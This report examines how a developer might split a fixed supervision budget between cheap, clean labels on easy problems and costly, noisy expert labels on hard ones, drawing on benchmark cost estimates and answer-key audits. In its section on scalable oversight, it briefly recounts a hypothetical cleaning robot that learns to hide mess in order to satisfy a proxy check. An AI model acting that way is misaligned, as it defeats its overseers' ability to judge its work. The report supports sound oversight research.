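# Clean labels on easy problems or noisy labels on hard ones: spending a fixed supervision budget

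## What is being compared

The first and largest stage of training a language model uses ordinary text, which nobody has to mark as right or wrong. Later stages use problems with answers that somebody has to write or check. Almost any adult can do this for arithmetic homework, but only a few people can do it for a question in quantum chemistry, and they charge more and make mistakes. A developer who wants a model to do well on difficult questions therefore has to decide which questions to pay for.

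Suppose the developer has $10,000 and cares only about accuracy on graduate-level science questions. It could spend the money on school-level problems like the 8,500 grade-school math word problems in GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). These are conceptually simple, and a second reader can check an answer quickly. Or it could spend the money on questions that resemble the target. *GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, 2023) describes 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Capable people from outside the field got most of them wrong, despite spending over half an hour on each with web access, and even specialists in the right field make mistakes. GPQA has no training set, as *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) points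 out, so anyone who wants training labels at that level has to commission them. The $10,000 would therefore buy either many reliable labels on school-level problems or far fewer, less reliable labels on graduate-level questions.

### Labels and their errors

In this report, a *label* is whatever a supervisor supplies for a problem: a final answer, a worked solution, or a judgement that somebody else's answer is right or wrong. We call the supervisor, who may be a person or another model, the *teacher*, and the model that trains on the labels the *student*.

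In one GSM8K problem, a man hires a driver to take him to work and back, 30 miles each way, five days a week for 50 weeks, at $2 a mile plus a $150 bonus every month. The yearly cost is $31,800. A label that gives only that figure is an *answer key*. A *trace* is a written step-by-step solution: 250 working days, $120 a day, $30,000 for the driving, $1,800 in bonuses, $31,800 in all. If the teacher mistakenly writes $1,500 for the bonuses in the fourth step, the final answer is then $31,500, which is wrong, although the other four steps are sound (the last addition is correct for the numbers that went into it).

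Labels that include a reasoning trace need two error rates. The *outcome error rate* is the share of labels whose final answer is wrong. The *step error rate* is the average share of steps in a trace that are wrong or irrelevant. An answer key has only an outcome error rate because it contains no steps. If a hundred five-step traces each had one wrong step that led to a wrong answer, the outcome error rate would be 100% and the step error rate 20%. *Guiding Through Complexity* (2024), a study of supervision for hard mathematics, treats the two measures separately for this reason.

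*Label noise* means wrong labels, and how the errors arise matters as well as how many there are. Errors are *random* if they have nothing to do with the problem, as when a tired typist hits the wrong key. They are *systematic* if they follow a pattern that the student can learn, as when every expert uses the same outdated formula. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) took correct labels on yes-or-no questions and flipped a fixed share of them, either at random or on the longest questions. The error rate is the same in both versions, but only in the second can a student learn the rule "long questions get the opposite answer". Whether an error counts as systematic depends partly on the student, since one model may learn a pattern that is too subtle for another. Expert errors on hard questions are presumably a mix of the two kinds, and the people buying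 the labels rarely know the proportions in advance.

### The budget

Let n_easy and n_hard stand for the numbers of labels the developer buys, c_easy and c_hard for the price of each, and B for the *supervision budget*, the fixed sum available for obtaining and checking labels. Then

n_easy × c_easy + n_hard × c_hard = B

If an easy label cost $2 and a hard one $50, each hard label would cost as much as 25 easy ones. A budget of $10,000 would then buy 5,000 easy labels, 200 hard ones, or a mixture such as 2,500 easy and 100 hard.

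The comparison depends on error rate as well as price. If 30% of the hard answers are wrong, the 200 hard labels contain 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and the developer does not know which are which. If wrong labels had no effect, the true price of a hard label would be $10,000 divided by 140, or about $71. But a wrong label might do harm and cancel out the benefit of some correct ones, or it might still be useful if it is a mostly sound trace with a slip near the end. Error rate also depends on price, since a second expert opinion on every hard question would reduce mistakes but double c_hard and halve n_hard.

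The remaining factor is *easy-to-hard transfer*, which is how much training on easy problems improves results on hard ones. School-level labels would be worthless for the developer's purpose if there were no transfer, while perfect transfer would leave no reason to buy hard labels, except perhaps to test the finished model. Hase and colleagues express transfer as a ratio, the Supervision Gap Recovered, which can vary with the model, the distance between the easy and hard problems, and whether the labels are keys or traces. Having 5,000 labels is also better than having 200 only if the student is still improving after the first 200.

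### How a student learns from labels

In *pretraining*, a model adjusts its parameters to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. That text includes textbooks, papers and forum threads, so the model has trained on a good deal of graduate-level material before anyone buys labels.

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on problems paired with labels. Each update raises the probability that the model gives to the label it was shown. Training minimises the average of −log p(label | problem), which has no term for whether the label is correct. The label can be a bare answer or a full trace. If it is a full trace, the model also learns to reproduce the steps.

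In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, the student writes its own solution, a program checks the final answer, and the solution earns a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which replaced the learned model of human preferences in an older training method with a verification function. The program checks mathematical answers against an answer key and, as *DéjàQ* (2026) notes, can check code with a suite of tests. According to *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), developers typically start RLVR from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Many use GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt against the student's other attempts at the same problem. RLVR does not require buying traces, because the student produces its own.

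Many versions of RLVR also penalise the student for drifting from its starting point, with a weight β on the penalty. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows that such training, if it ran perfectly, would multiply each solution's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 0.1, a rewarded solution gains a factor of e^10, about 22,000, over an unrewarded one. A correct solution that the student first produced once in 10,000 attempts would then become its answer more than two times in three, but one that it would practically never have produced stays out of reach. If the answer key is wrong, solutions that reach the key's wrong answer gain the factor of 22,000 instead.

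That calculation leads to a distinction needed to interpret much of the later evidence. Training may *elicit* knowledge the pretrained model already has, or it may *teach* something new. Li and Liu think it is too coarse to assign elicitation to supervised fine-tuning and discovery to reinforcement learning, as is commonly done, and the formula supports them. Reinforcement learning under a heavy penalty mostly reweights behaviour the model already had, while fine-tuning on traces from a stronger teacher can give the student behaviour it would not have reached alone.

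Elicitation should need far fewer labels than teaching, and Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why with two toy models. In the elicitation model, the student already has the right skill among m candidates and only needs to learn which one the task calls for. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it could truthfully reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One well-chosen example rules out every candidate but the right one. With 1,000 candidates, that example would remove about 10 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 1,000), even if its label were only a yes or a no. The teaching model is like collecting a full set of picture cards from cereal packets. If a task has n separate concepts, each example shows one of them at random, and the student must see all of them, it needs roughly n log n examples. For 100 concepts, the expected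 number is about 520, assuming that seeing each concept once is enough. Donoway, Joren and colleagues offer both models as illustrations, not as descriptions of how neural networks learn.

If the model has already learned the graduate-level chemistry, the developer with $10,000 may need only school-level labels to elicit it. Hase and colleagues conjecture something similar, that easy data elicits skills regardless of how hard the problems are. But then a handful of labels might be enough, and being able to afford 5,000 of them matters less than it seems. If the model hasn't learned the chemistry, no amount of school arithmetic will teach it, and the model has to learn it from the hard labels, even though some are wrong.

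### What counts as hard

Hase and colleagues list several ways a question can be hard for people. It may require special training, take longer to answer, leave people less sure of their answers, or divide equally qualified people who accept that a right answer exists. A dependable way to answer it, such as running an experiment, may exist but be slow, costly or noisy. Existing datasets seldom record any of this directly, so researchers use proxies such as school grade, an expert's rating, the number of reasoning steps, and the length of the question or answer. Some of these are crude. For example, Burns and colleagues remark that a long question may be easier for a small model because it supplies more context.

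Other studies call a question "hard" when a model fails it. In part of their work, Burns and colleagues train a series of models of increasing size on correct labels and define a question's difficulty by the smallest size from which the models consistently get it right. If the second of four models fails and the others succeed, the question gets the difficulty of the third. Difficulty for models can differ from difficulty for people. In chess, Burns and colleagues warn, a puzzle that people find easy may be hard for a model, and vice versa.

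Problems that are harder for people have labels that cost more and are wrong more often, but how much a correct label could change the student depends on the problem's difficulty for the student. A label for a question that baffles most chemists but that the model already answers correctly is about the worst one to buy. Results from a study that sorts problems by one kind of difficulty don't necessarily apply to the other. "Hard" here means hard for people unless otherwise stated.

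GPQA Diamond is a widely used selection of 198 GPQA questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) says that these are questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered incorrectly. The test set therefore consists of questions that require expertise but excludes those that the expert checkers got wrong. A developer who commissions new labels would have to pay for similar filtering.

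### Where the question comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the wider problem its usual name, *scalable oversight*. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. A person could judge the robot's work properly by inspecting the office for several hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that signal may learn to hide the mess. The paper asks how best to use a "limited oversight budget", and one of its proposals is to reveal the true reward on only a small fraction of the robot's attempts while still judging it on all of them. In a variant, the robot requests the evaluations that would be most useful, which is close to choosing which problems to label.

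The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the problem to two practical difficulties: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and complex behaviour is hard to evaluate at all. In a supervision budget, these correspond to the price of labels and their error rate. Much of the later theory concentrates on the second difficulty, which is the harder one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, addresses tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that such work has neglected an earlier question, whether the model learns the intended function from its training. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) return to the 2016 emphasis on cost and divide a fixed budget between cheap, unreliable labels and careful ones. However, both kinds of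 label are applied to questions of the same difficulty, so only the care taken in labelling varies.

Burns and colleagues turned the worry about unreliable supervisors into an experiment that anyone with two models could run. They were thinking of future systems more capable than any human supervisor, and since no such system existed to test, they let a small model play the human. The procedure has three steps. They fine-tune the small model on correct labels and have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tune a much larger model on those labels. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out what it could have done with perfect supervision. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

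(student on weak labels − weak teacher) / (student on correct labels − weak teacher)

A score of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as if the teacher had made no mistakes. Elicitation is again the reason to hope for a score above 0. A capable student only needs the teacher's labels to show it which task to do, and it may then correctly answer questions that the teacher could not.

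The same paper treats separately the case where a supervisor can label easy examples reliably but cannot label hard ones, and calls learning from the easy examples alone *easy-to-hard generalization*. This corresponds to spending the whole budget on easy problems. Fine-tuning on a weak teacher's labels for all examples resembles spending it on noisy labels for hard problems.

Training a large model on a small model's labels is an imperfect analogy for training it on human labels, and the authors give two reasons for caution. First, a large model may be better at imitating human mistakes than a small model's, because it has absorbed so much human writing. This concern applies fully to expert labels, since the experts' habitual errors may well be in the pretraining text too. Second, the pretraining text already contains human-level answers to many of the tasks, which could make the knowledge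 unusually easy to bring out. This weakens the analogy for superhuman systems, but much less for a developer buying graduate-level chemistry answers, because people have long been writing about chemistry at that level.

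## What labels on easy and hard problems cost

To find out when a language model is cheaper than a person, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, estimated the cost of hiring somebody qualified to answer one question from each of several well-known test sets. They multiplied an hourly rate by the time a question takes. The test sets include GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and AIME (an American contest that gives strong high-school students three hours for 15 problems). The last column below divides the low and high ends of each price range by the corresponding ends of the GSM8K range.

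| Questions | Qualification | Hourly rate | Minutes each | Cost each | Multiple of GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Basic numeracy | $10–20 | 0.04 | $0.01–0.02 | about 0.005 |
| GSM8K | Basic arithmetic reasoning | $33–55 | 3.7 | $2–3.50 | 1 |
| MATH-500 | Strong competition-level problem solving | $35–60 | 12 | $7–12 | about 3.5 |
| AIME | Advanced high-school contest skills | $45–100 | 12 | $9–20 | 4.5–6 |
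| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level expertise in the field | $100 | 35 | $58 | 17–29 |

On these figures, a graduate-level answer costs 17 to 29 times as much as a grade-school one, mostly because the specialist takes more than nine times as long over each question. The specialist also charges two to three times as much per hour as the arithmetic tutor. The cost rises much less from grade-school to competition mathematics because the hourly rates are nearly the same.

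These are rough estimates. For GSM8K, Erol and colleagues combined the speed of crowdworkers, who solved about four problems in 15 minutes under time pressure, with the hourly rate of private mathematics tutors. Crowdworkers who answered short questions about social bias for another dataset earned around $15 an hour, and at that rate a GSM8K answer would cost 93 cents. The 12 minutes for AIME is the length of the contest divided by the number of problems. MATH-500 gets the same 12 minutes, although some of its problems are fairly routine.

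A bigger problem with the GPQA figure is that it uses the 35 minutes non-experts spent on a question, and a specialist should be quicker. In NYU's 2024 blog post *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, GPQA's lead author David Rein suggests about 15 minutes for a specialist to attempt somebody else's question, at an average of almost $100 an hour. An answer would then cost about $25, or 7 to 13 times as much as a GSM8K answer. Pairing the 35-minute estimate with crowdworker wages for GSM8K gives a ratio of about 63.

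Prices also depend on where the labellers live. When Erol and colleagues repeated the exercise with Indian hourly rates, the price of a GSM8K answer fell to between $0.25 and $0.56, but that of a GPQA answer only to between $23 and $29. The ratio of the two prices rose to between 52 and 95. The specialist rate came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace with clients in many countries, and the school-level rate from a site for hiring tutors in India. The ratio probably rose because specialists can sell their time abroad more easily than arithmetic tutors can. A developer who recruits wherever labour is cheapest would save proportionally more on easy labels than on hard ones.

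### Writing, answering, explaining and checking

All of these prices are for answering a question that already exists. Rein's breakdown for GPQA also covers writing and checking the question. It allows 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each of two specialists to check it, and 20 minutes for each of three non-experts to attempt it. The total is two hours, or about $200 per question: $50 for the writing, $50 for the specialists and $100 for the non-experts. Rein describes the split as approximate, and the non-experts actually spent over 35 minutes per question.

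Half of the $200 therefore went to showing that the question was hard for non-experts. A test meant to require expertise needs this evidence, but training data doesn't. A developer could leave out the non-experts and pay about $100 for a new question, its answer and two expert checks.

GPQA cost around $120,000 in total, excluding Rein's own salary. That is $268 per question for the 448 questions in the main set, or $606 per question for the 198 in GPQA Diamond. The Diamond figure is higher because it includes the cost of the questions that failed the filter.

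Questions cost much more to write when they have to be too hard for the best models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 2,500 questions, mostly from professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000, or $200 per published question. For the remaining questions, the reward was co-authorship of the paper. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question that leading models would fail. About 13,000 questions passed that test, and each then received one to three first-round reviews from people with graduate degrees. The prize pool comes to about $38 for each question reviewed, so much of the work was effectively unpaid.

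FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is at the expensive end. Scientific American reported a reward of $7,500 for each problem in its hardest tier that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. A developer buying training data also wants problems that the student model fails, but these should be easier to find if the student is much weaker than the best model available.

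Answering problems like these is also expensive. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. At GPQA's rate of $100 an hour, five hours would cost $500 and three eight-hour days $2,400. Epoch AI has paid less than that in a contest for human solvers. Its announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, guaranteed each participant $150 for four and a half hours, plus a share of $10,000 for the top performers. The guaranteed pay comes to about $33 an hour, which is no more than the bottom of the range for a grade-school tutor.

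People presumably accept such terms because they enjoy the problems or want to be part of the project. Rein writes that most of the top experts already have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income, so a benchmark has to rely on their interest in contributing. That may work for a few hundred questions that lead to a paper, but it is less likely to work for a company that wants 20,000 labels for a private training run. Such a company would probably have to pay higher rates than academic projects do.

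The price of a full worked solution is harder to isolate. Phan and colleagues required a detailed rationale with every question, so their prizes paid for the question, the answer key and the trace together. For a GSM8K problem, a trace should add little to the price, because it is just the few lines of arithmetic that the teacher has to do anyway. A hard multiple-choice question may have a shortcut. One of the specialists who checked a GPQA question on quantum computing remarked that a solver could skip the calculation and find the right option by elimination. Elimination works well for producing an answer key, but a student trained on the resulting trace would learn how to eliminate options and would never see the calculation. Writing out the calculation would take somebody more time, so the difference in price between a key and a trace probably grows with difficulty.

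The cost of checking is well documented for one project, *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025). Language models wrote mathematics questions and answers based on GSM8K and a harder competition dataset. Thirty graduate students in science and engineering and ten reviewers were then hired to find the mistakes, which took two months and cost about $50,000. The finished benchmark has 4,000 questions and 2,000 answers, so each item cost just over $8. The cost per item checked was lower, since some items didn't make it into the final set.

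The annotators had to solve each question before they judged it, so checking included answering. Two reviewers then checked every label. Low wages probably explain why all this cost no more than a single MATH-500 answer at American tutoring rates, since $50,000 divided among 40 people is $1,250 each for the two months. Liang and colleagues don't give separate costs for the easier and harder items, so the project doesn't show how quickly the price of checking rises with difficulty. GPQA suggests that it rises about as quickly as the price of answering, since the specialists checked a question by trying to answer it.

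### How these ratios compare with two to one

In their budget comparison, Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. The documented prices imply much larger ratios for a developer choosing between school-level and graduate-level questions. The next table shows these ratios, based on a price of $2 to $3.50 for a GSM8K answer. Its two bottom rows include the cost of the non-expert attempts and of all the rejected questions.

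| Purchase | Price | GSM8K answers for the same money | Number for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's answer to an existing GPQA-style question, 15 minutes | $25 | 7–13 | 400 |
| The same answer, 35 minutes | $58 | 17–29 | 170 |
| New GPQA-style question and answer, with two specialist checks | $100 | 29–50 | 100 |
| Question that qualifies for the main GPQA set | $268 | 77–134 | 37 |
| Question that qualifies for GPQA Diamond | $606 | 173–303 | 16 |

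A cost ratio of two is reasonable for neighbouring levels of difficulty, where similar people can label both kinds of problem and the harder kind takes somewhat longer. AIME answers, for example, cost less than twice as much as MATH-500 answers. If easy labels are the better purchase at two to one, they are better by a wider margin at 17 to one, provided that the student can still learn from the extra ones. A result that favours hard labels at two to one may not hold at the higher ratio.

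If anything, the table understates the cost gap between easy and hard labels, because it assumes the developer pays for every easy one. GSM8K and many other collections of school-level problems already exist with answers, so the first several thousand easy labels can be free. A developer who wants GPQA-style training questions has to pay from the first one.

### Labels written by models

So far we have assumed a human teacher. Erol and colleagues also recorded the price of having ten language models answer the same questions. They sampled up to 128 questions from each set and ran every model eight times on each question. The ten included OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both released in January 2025 and trained to reason at length before answering.

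| Questions | o3-mini, cost per attempt | o3-mini, correct | DeepSeek-R1, cost per attempt | DeepSeek-R1, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | $0.002 | 93% | $0.005 | 93% |
| MATH-500 | $0.005 | 89% | $0.01 | 94% |
| AIME | $0.02 | 77% | $0.04 | 61% |
| GPQA Diamond | $0.01 | 72% | $0.04 | 55% |

An o3-mini attempt at a GPQA question costs about five times as much as one at a GSM8K question, so hard labels are still more expensive. But both prices are so low that the ratio hardly matters. At a cent per attempt, $10,000 would pay for a million attempts, while a specialist would charge thousands of times more.

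Models also change the price of traces relative to keys. The developer pays for every token (a word or word fragment) the model produces, and most of those tokens are reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 displays its reasoning, so the trace comes with the answer at no extra charge, while a human specialist would charge extra to write one.

These prices have been falling quickly. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, answered 74% of the GPQA questions correctly at 25 cents an attempt. Eight weeks later, o3-mini got 72% at one cent an attempt. Erol and colleagues found that the expected cost of a correct answer to difficult mathematics problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. All ten models are now old, so the same accuracy very likely costs less today.

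The remaining difficulty is knowing which answers are correct. *Cost-of-Pass* calculates the cost of a correct answer by dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. For o3-mini on GPQA, this is roughly $0.01 / 0.72, or 1.4 cents. But a developer would pay more than that unless the correct answers could be identified for free. Erol and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a small model that picks one of the four GPQA options at random. It is right about a quarter of the time and costs almost nothing, so it beats every serious model by their measure, but it would be useless as a source of labels. They recommend excluding such guessers and acknowledge that their main results leave out the cost of verification.

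By their figures, the average cost of a correct answer drops from $58 to $8.18 if o3-mini answers the GPQA questions and a $58 expert answers the ones it never gets right. Nearly all of the $8.18 is the expert's fee, because o3-mini failed all eight attempts on about one question in seven. A developer without the answers wouldn't know which questions those were, and taking the model's most common answer wouldn't help with them, since none of the eight attempts was right. Having a specialist check every question, at $25 each, would cost about three times the $8.18.

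Having another model do the checking would be much cheaper, but the models that Liang and colleagues tested were not good enough to replace people. On 800 answers to GSM8K-style questions, the best of 14 language models judged 82% correctly, while calling every answer correct would have scored 80%. The models were more useful on 1,200 answers to harder questions, where the best one scored 79% and calling every answer correct would have scored 63%, but it still misjudged about one answer in five. These models are out of date, and newer ones may well do better.

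Model-written labels can raise or lower the price ratio between hard and easy labels. Where a model is as reliable as a specialist, hard labels cost a few cents and the developer can buy both kinds freely. Where it isn't, the developer still needs a specialist to check the hard labels at $25 or more each, while unchecked GSM8K labels cost a fifth of a cent and are mostly right, a ratio of more than 10,000 to one. As models improve, fewer problems will need a specialist, but the rest will increasingly resemble those in FrontierMath, where a single answer can take days.

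## How often expert answers to hard problems are wrong

In the $10,000 example, we assumed that 30% of the expert answers to hard questions were wrong. Companies seldom publish checks of the training labels they buy, so the best evidence on whether 30% is realistic comes from benchmarks, the test sets developers use to compare models. Specialists wrote the answers to several difficult benchmarks, and other specialists have since checked those answers.

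### Wrong answers, faulty questions and honest disagreement

Some answers are plainly wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a physics question from Humanity's Last Exam whose author confused three energies and got a negative value for a quantity that has to be positive. A second specialist who worked through the problem would probably have noticed the error.

In other cases the question is flawed. A chemistry question in the same exam used incorrect molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy its conditions, and the reviewers had to correct the question. Questions can also be ambiguous, so that two specialists read them differently and are both right.

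Specialists can also disagree in good faith. Another question from the exam concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the first accepts or rejects. It asks what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both. The question's writer answered "less than 1", because drafting and checking use different routines on the graphics chip, which produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, which follows from the mathematics of the algorithm. They count the original answer as an error, but an engineer who has measured such rates might well defend it.

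Many audits measure how often experts disagree rather than how often they are wrong, which can overstate random errors and miss systematic ones. Suppose two specialists each get 10% of the questions wrong, independently, and never make the same mistake. They will disagree on 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the questions, almost twice the error rate of either. But if both learned the same outdated formula, they will agree on the same wrong answer wherever they use it, and the audit will miss the error.

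Some disagreement also remains after discussion. In *LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with bachelor's degrees looked for the first wrong step in model-written solutions to science and logic problems. When they disagreed, they had up to two rounds to read each other's reasons and change their minds or argue back. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of the solutions, either because there was still no majority or because the annotators found no error in a solution whose final answer contradicted the answer key. All three annotators agreed on only 76% of the remaining solutions. Spending more on checking would not necessarily have resolved the other disagreements.

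### Specialists answering GPQA

GPQA provides something close to an error rate for a specialist's answer to someone else's question, priced earlier at $25. Rein and Bowman report that specialists in the right field chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the specialists recognised in retrospect.

The specialists' own mistakes therefore account for the difference of nine percentage points. The remaining 26% could be faulty questions, wrong answer keys, or mistakes that the specialists didn't recognise. A developer who bought their first answers as labels would have an outcome error rate of at least 9%, and 35% if the questions and keys were all correct. The 30% in our example is towards the upper end of that range.

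These error rates are for single answers, whereas GPQA Diamond was filtered using two expert checks per question. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) mark seven of its 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable. So hard labels can be fairly clean if the developer pays several specialists per question and discards the questions they dispute. At GPQA's prices, this costs up to $606 per question. Filtering also removes some questions that had correct keys but were difficult even for specialists, and these may have been the most useful for training.

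### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models failed, and did not require reviewers to spend more than five minutes checking each one. By comparison, Rein allows a specialist 15 minutes to attempt a GPQA question.

Phan and colleagues later ran two audits of 200 questions each. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set and about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The subset's figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed.

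An outside audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found a higher error rate. FutureHouse used one of its agents and independent specialists to examine the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that the literature supported about half of the answers, while about 20% depended on interpretation.

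The two audits conflict less than their headline figures of 18% and 29% suggest. FutureHouse's counting method is closer to the rule under which one dissenter suffices, and 25% and 29% are statistically indistinguishable in samples of this size. FutureHouse's test also doesn't establish whether an answer is true, because a published paper can contradict a correct answer, particularly in biology, and a wrong answer may never have been contradicted in print.

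Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Several language models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the faulty ones, which led to 1,143 corrected questions. The other 689 remained undecided.

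The 73% figure is too high an estimate of how much of the exam was wrong, because some of the repairs changed only the written solution, and many of the undecided questions depended on unstated conventions or on expertise the reviewers lacked. The scores of the models that Zhai and colleagues tested give a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points, from 14% to 52%, on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by just under 10 points on the full text-only set. Scores on the unchanged questions should have stayed the same, so the changed ones must make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

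About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore needed a change to the question or the answer key, and some of the undecided ones presumably did too. However, some changes only repaired notation, and the reviewers' use of models may have biased the results. If reviewers check questions most closely where models disagree with the key, they will find more errors there, and the models' scores will rise when those errors are corrected.

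The written solutions were invalid more often than the answers. Among the mathematics questions that didn't pass the first check, 37% of the answers were invalid, compared with 66% of the solutions. The figures for biology and medicine were almost the same. A developer who buys expert traces for hard problems should expect more faults in the reasoning than in the final answers.

Zhai and colleagues marked each solution as a whole, though, so these figures are not step error rates. A single bad step or missing assumption could make a solution invalid. The most common fault in the mathematics solutions was missing information, so many of the invalid ones may consist mostly of correct steps.

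### Why questions that models fail have more wrong keys

Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that models failed, which probably explains much of the error in its answer key. A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the key is wrong, and the filter keeps the question in either case.

Suppose that experts submit 10,000 questions, that 5% of the answer keys are wrong, and that the organisers keep only the questions where models' answers don't match the key. Models match 80% of the 9,500 right keys, so 1,900 of those questions are kept. They match only 5% of the 500 wrong keys, because they would have to make the same mistake as the expert, so 475 of those are kept. Of the 2,375 questions kept, 20% therefore have wrong keys. Selection alone has quadrupled the error rate. Among the 7,625 discarded questions, only 25 keys are wrong, or 0.3%.

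The effect gets stronger as models improve, because they answer more of the sound questions correctly while the wrong keys stay in.

| Right keys the models match | Right keys they miss | Wrong keys they miss | Wrong keys among the questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5,700 | 475 | 8% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 475 | 20% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |

Humanity's Last Exam had similar proportions to the middle row. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions (roughly 19%) got past the models, compared with 24% in the example. If 5% of submissions had wrong answer keys and nearly all of those got through, about 3,300 of the 13,000, or a quarter, would have been wrong before the reviewers started. The real starting rate is unknown, and some people presumably submitted several versions of the same question. But experts needn't be wrong very often to produce the error rates the auditors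 found.

The prizes may have made wrong answer keys more common. A contributor earned nothing for a question that a model answered correctly, and a model will usually be marked wrong if the key is subtly wrong. Even an honest expert who tries ten questions on the models and submits the two they "got wrong" has applied the same filter before the organisers see anything.

A developer who pays only for labels on questions the student fails faces the same problem. The increase is modest with a weak student, as in the top row, but with a strong one, half of the apparently useful labels could be wrong, so the developer would need to have them checked before using them.

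### Research mathematics and physics

Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, and other mathematicians vetted them before publication. But in May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June after a human review and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

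Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in FrontierMath's three lower tiers and removed another five. In the research-level Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven. In total, it corrected or removed 43% of the lower-tier problems and 38% of those in Tier 4, so within FrontierMath there is no sign that the harder problems had more errors. It removed a larger share of Tier 4, 14% compared with under 2% of the lower tiers, perhaps because the Tier 4 problems were harder to repair.

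The changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from faulty wording, so the share of answers Epoch AI found to be wrong is at most 42%. An earlier second review of 35 problems found only two wrong answers, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. With so small a sample, the true rate could have been as high as about 19%, but not 42%. Either most of the faults corrected in 2026 were in the questions, or the earlier reviewers missed many wrong answers. Both are plausible, the second because reviewers who don't solve a problem themselves may only check that the argument looks reasonable.

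Physicists have found a similar share of faults in CritPt, a benchmark of 70 challenges. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), a faculty member or a researcher endorsed by one reviewed each of 56 challenges in their own subfield. They found errors in 21, or 38%, then repaired 19 and excluded two. The official solutions are secret, so the reviewers had to solve the problems themselves. Their review thoroughly tested whether the questions can be answered as written, but it didn't measure how many of the official answers are wrong. The problem also occurs outside science. *SALUS* (2026) reports errors in 34% of a random sample of 200 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark of database queries.

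### Whether easy labels are clean

The evidence so far suggests that expert labels on hard problems are noisy. The case for using labels on easy problems also requires that they be much cleaner, which still needs checking.

The model scores in the previous section put a rough upper limit on the share of GSM8K answer keys that are wrong. Both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 matched 93% of the keys, so no more than about 7% can be wrong, unless the models had memorised wrong keys or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. The true share is probably lower, because some of the mismatches must have been the models' own errors. The same reasoning gives only a loose limit for GPQA Diamond, where the best score was 74% and up to 26% of the keys could be wrong.

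In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, the researchers went back to the original exam whenever at most one model agreed with the answer key. They found two wrong keys among 25 multiple-choice questions from a high-school exam, but none among 40 questions from an introductory college test or eight at doctoral level. Two out of 25 is 8%, but with so few questions the underlying rate could be as low as 1% or as high as 26%.

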